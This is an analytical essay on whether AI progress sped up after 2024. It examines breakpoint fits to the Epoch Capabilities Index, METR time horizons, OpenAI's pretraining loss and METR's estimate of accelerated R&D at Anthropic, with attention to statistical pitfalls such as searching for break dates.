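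In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could produce a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was not a very large jump. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth rate after the January update at about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026.

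One missed number does not refute a whole scenario. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the scenario was too slow on this measure and too fast on the other.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. Faisal reports that Naam put the time horizons at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those from the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

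Most of that gap probably reflects the kind of task. METR's suite consists largely of self-contained problems that a program can grade, while company work depends on unstated context and often has no clear pass or fail. If the two horizons differed only by a constant factor, their growth would have the same shape, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months at one company is weaker evidence than METR's longer record, but the exponential may hold only for work that is easy to check.

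## Did AI progress speed up in 2024? Tests for a change of slope

Several measures of AI capability have risen faster since about 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. METR's time horizons also began to double more quickly. Records set in 2026 fit the faster pace much better than a single steady one, so the speed-up is probably real. Its date and cause are less certain, partly because analysts chose the date by testing thousands and keeping the one that fit best. In November 2026 METR reported two further accelerations, in OpenAI's pretraining loss and in Anthropic's models.

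### How the index works

Anson Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each AI gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope, α, is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. The study estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so none covers the whole period, but their overlap lets the fit compare two models that never took the same test.

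The fit ignores release dates, so it cannot create a trend from them. Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Equal steps on this scale need not be equal gains in ability, and the same is true of minutes in METR's measure.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that scored higher than all earlier ones. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the slope may change. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

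The table compares the bent line with simpler curves. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) resembles BIC but has a fixed penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better for both. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the quadratic row comes from fitting one to the same 17 published scores.

| Curve | Free parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
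| Quadratic | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The joined lines do best, but the quadratic is close behind on BIC, so the data only weakly favour a sudden change over a gradual one.

The evidence from before the break is thin. The first line rests on only six record-setters, four of which came out between December 2021 and March 2022. The other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The early scores are also imprecise, with an interval of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI warned about the older data but found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

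Epoch AI tested how stable the break was by drawing new sets of scores from the real ones with replacement. The ratio of the two slopes had a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, and the break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Across 2,000 resampled sets of record-setters, the joined lines beat the straight line 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. These percentages don't show how often a bend would appear by chance, because if the real scores bend through luck, most sets drawn from them will bend too.

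### The price of searching for a date

Epoch AI searched for the date of the bend, so an ordinary p-value for it would be too small. The usual theory behind such tests also fails, because if the trend has no bend, there is no true breakpoint to estimate. The statistician Robert Davies analysed this problem in 1977, and in 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated corrected thresholds for tests with an unknown break date.

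In a standard case from Andrews's work, one coefficient may change at any date except in the first and last 15% of the data. The test statistic must then exceed about 8.9 to reach a p-value of 0.05, compared with 3.8 if the date is fixed in advance. A p-value of 0.003 calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance is therefore only borderline.

Trying 5,000 dates is still far from running 5,000 separate tests, because two lines that bend a day apart are almost identical. A bound of the kind that Davies derived, adapted to joined lines with independent, normally distributed errors, gives approximately

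p = p₀ + (V / π) × (S₂ / S₁)^((n − 4) / 2).

Here p₀ is the ordinary p-value for a fixed date, S₁ and S₂ are the squared errors of the straight and bent lines, and n is the number of points. V measures how much the candidate bent lines differ from one another. It is about 3.7 for the release dates of these 17 models, and adding more candidate dates between the same limits would hardly change it.

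Epoch AI's AIC scores imply that the bend reduced the squared error by about 42%. If the date of the bend had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. Searching for the best date adds about 0.035, which raises it to about 0.04. The same formula suggests that if the true trend were a straight line with independent noise, a bend would get the better AIC score up to a third of the time and the better BIC score about one time in six. The evidence for a bend is therefore only barely significant at the usual 0.05 level after correcting for the search, and that correction assumes independent errors.

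### A null model for the whole index

A simulated null can drop that assumption and can also copy the selection of records. For the index, it would work as follows:

1. Fit a single straight trend to the scores of all 149 models, and measure how widely the models scatter around it.
2. Give each model an artificial score at its real release date, equal to the trend plus random scatter. Add measurement error, with larger errors for the older models.
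3. Keep only the artificial models that beat all earlier ones.
4. Fit one line to these records, then search the same range of dates for the best pair of joined lines. Note the percentage by which the bend reduces the squared error.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often the reduction is at least 42%.

Starting from all the models matters because the number of competitors has grown. If models scatter around a steady trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five should be about 6 points above the trend and the best of fifty about 11. If the number of serious models grew from five to fifty, the best score would rise about 5 points relative to the trend even if models did not improve any faster on average. Those 5 points are more than half a year of progress at the old pace.

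Correlated errors are harder to simulate. Developers build each model on earlier ones, and models from the same period take many of the same tests, so a misjudged benchmark can shift several scores together. In the extreme case, every deviation is permanent and the scores follow a random walk with drift, the null model that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. The record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's later data imply yearly shocks of roughly 4.6 points. The first segment lasted 2.3 years and the second 1.6, so chance differences between the two slopes would have a standard deviation of

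4.6 × √(1/2.3 + 1/1.6) ≈ 4.7 points a year.

The real difference was 7.1, or about one and a half standard deviations. Chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten, even if the date had been chosen in advance. This null is probably too harsh, because some of the shocks are temporary measurement errors. A fair p-value would probably fall between those from the two calculations.

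### How often the method gives false alarms

The closest published test is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues simulated scores for artificial models and benchmarks in which capability suddenly began to grow faster, then fitted a bent line to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. When they raised the noise from half the usual level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long.

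They also ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommended using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On the real data, the estimated break was in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Including models from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024. The false-alarm rates are not p-values for this result, because they come from simulations with different amounts of data. But they show that fitting a bent line to the frontier will often produce an acceleration that isn't there.

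### The break in METR's horizons

METR had only six data points when it first noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The new task suite later made the trend since 2024 even steeper. Analyses of the time horizons differ on when the change happened. Epoch AI searched for the date, put it in October 2024 and estimated a 40% acceleration.

Another analyst, writing on an online forum, found an earlier date for the break. The analyst removed a random 20% of METR's record-setters a few thousand times and searched for the break each time. Half of the resulting dates lay between late February and early May 2024, but 5% fell at or before the start of 2023. Like resampling, this procedure tests whether the break depends on a few points, but not whether noise could have produced it.

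The horizons are also less independent of the index than they look. Both cover many of the same models, and in Ho's data capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain why both sped up in 2024.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could make progress appear to speed up, because a steadily improving AI would pass through that range quickly. The timing roughly fits, since the frontier horizon rose from under 10 minutes in early 2024 to about 30 by October. But horizons kept doubling quickly through 2025, when they were well above the range, so the flat stretch can explain only part of the steepening.

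### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves instead of testing for one bend. They included a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola and a line with one break whose position was found by search. Another, the "reasoning split", used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

The researchers judged the curves by expanding-window prediction. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation to the fitting set and repeated. Their main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months.

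They applied it to four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined score for several maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, a straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than accelerating curves, and the reasoning split did best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so they could not determine a precise growth rate.

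WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The report suggested that recent training may not have targeted this kind of task, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It also noted that WeirdML had only about a year of data before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

To decide which curves were close to the best, the researchers dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days, and checked whether the ranking changed. They called this approximate and not a formal statistical test. Simulating data from a straight trend would have shown how often accelerating curves rank best by chance. The researchers also made the reasoning split already knowing that reasoning models would matter, which no forecaster knew in early 2024.

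### The records of 2026

Epoch AI's updated scores, published in September 2026, allow a cleaner test because four of the record-setting models came out in 2026, after the December 2025 data used in the first analysis. The table takes the three curves fitted to the original 17 models and extends them to the release dates of these four.

| Record-setter | Release | Score | Straight line | Two joined lines | Quadratic |
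|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |

All four scores are within 1.5 points of both accelerating curves and at least 3 points above the straight line. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, which has moved some older scores by about a point, but that is too little to account for the gap from the straight line. This is the best evidence that progress was faster after 2024. It does not show whether the change was sudden or gradual, because the joined lines and the quadratic make nearly the same predictions.

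The test is less decisive if it includes the months without a new record. No model in the September data had beaten Claude Fable 5. By then the joined lines had reached 166.5 and the straight line 159.4, and the real frontier was about midway between them.

### What might have caused it

Reasoning models are the leading explanation. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and developers then put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In its September analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

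September 2024 is five months after the best-fitting break and just outside its 90% interval. Part of this gap comes from the method. When reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already nearly 5 points above the other one. The method fits two lines that must meet, so when the data jump, it tends to place the break too early.

The best score among non-reasoning models, however, rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. GPT-4 was so far ahead that no other model in the September data beat it for almost a year. An early outlier in a series makes later growth look slow, as AlphaGo Zero did for training compute, so some of the apparent speed-up is the end of the slow period after GPT-4.

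More frequent releases could also make progress look faster, since the frontier only moves when somebody releases a better model. The April report tried to remove this effect by filling in the days between records with a straight line, and by repeating the analysis with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held in both cases. Release frequency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the apparent speedup, although the growing number of competitors may have contributed.

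A third possibility is that developers train their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward the model automatically. Ho and colleagues used a permutation test to look for a related problem, comparing benchmarks that major AI companies had reported in their own publications with benchmarks the companies had not reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the average rate.

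They then split the benchmarks at random and measured the same difference. The p-values ran from 0.1 to 0.37, so chance could have produced a gap this large. But this tested whether scores were higher on the reported benchmarks, not whether they had begun to rise faster. It also would not detect a bias common to both groups, such as a preference for tasks with checkable answers. Of the four measures, only WeirdML shows any hint of such a bias, and its record is short.

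How long the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in the amount of computation it uses. Once it has caught up, the faster growth should end, leaving the long-run trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

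In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of the 13 models and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on it.

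The evidence that progress sped up is more reliable than the estimate of how much. The old slope is close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the loss had really been falling by 0.03 a year before the break, the new pace would be about 5 times as fast, but if it had been falling by 0.015 a year, the new pace would be about 10 times as fast. With only 13 models and a short period after the break, the break date and the new slope are probably uncertain too.

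One null model for these data is a smooth scaling law, under which the loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor. A sharp acceleration counts against this model unless compute or algorithms also improved much faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposed a different "null hypothesis to beat", in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and the delayed gains all arrived at once in early 2026. Progress would then be unusually slow before the break and unusually fast after it, so neither period would show the long-run pace.

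A bent line fits both a lasting acceleration and a temporary catch-up. Data from later models could distinguish them, because after a catch-up the loss should go back to falling more slowly. Loss curves from other companies would also help, because an improvement in AI research itself should produce a similar break at other leading developers, whereas a delay at OpenAI should affect only OpenAI's curve. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December, but the two companies' losses are directly comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

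According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted that two other capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, did not show the same break in trend. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The loss record therefore cannot confirm or refute the 2024 speed-up, which probably came largely from a stage of training that it doesn't measure.

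### Anthropic's models

The other claim is about Anthropic alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

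To check this figure, METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is wider than the interval, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the noise. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

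Outsiders cannot repeat most of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Epoch AI's public scores also suggest a speed-up. Anthropic's best score rose about 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly 16 points in the next eight months.

One rival explanation is a jump, in which a single strong model lifts the line without changing the pace afterwards. METR argued in its assessment against a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and this version fitted well. A jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart with only a handful of models, as they were in 2024.

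The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, split the public index by company and proposed another explanation. The 2024 speed-up was visible for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's, whose pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic may have made the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of the whole frontier on top of the 2024 speed-up, the index should have risen about 30 points a year. The best public models' scores rose at about half that rate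 through June 2026. A second doubling could still appear in models released since then, or in ones that Anthropic has not released.
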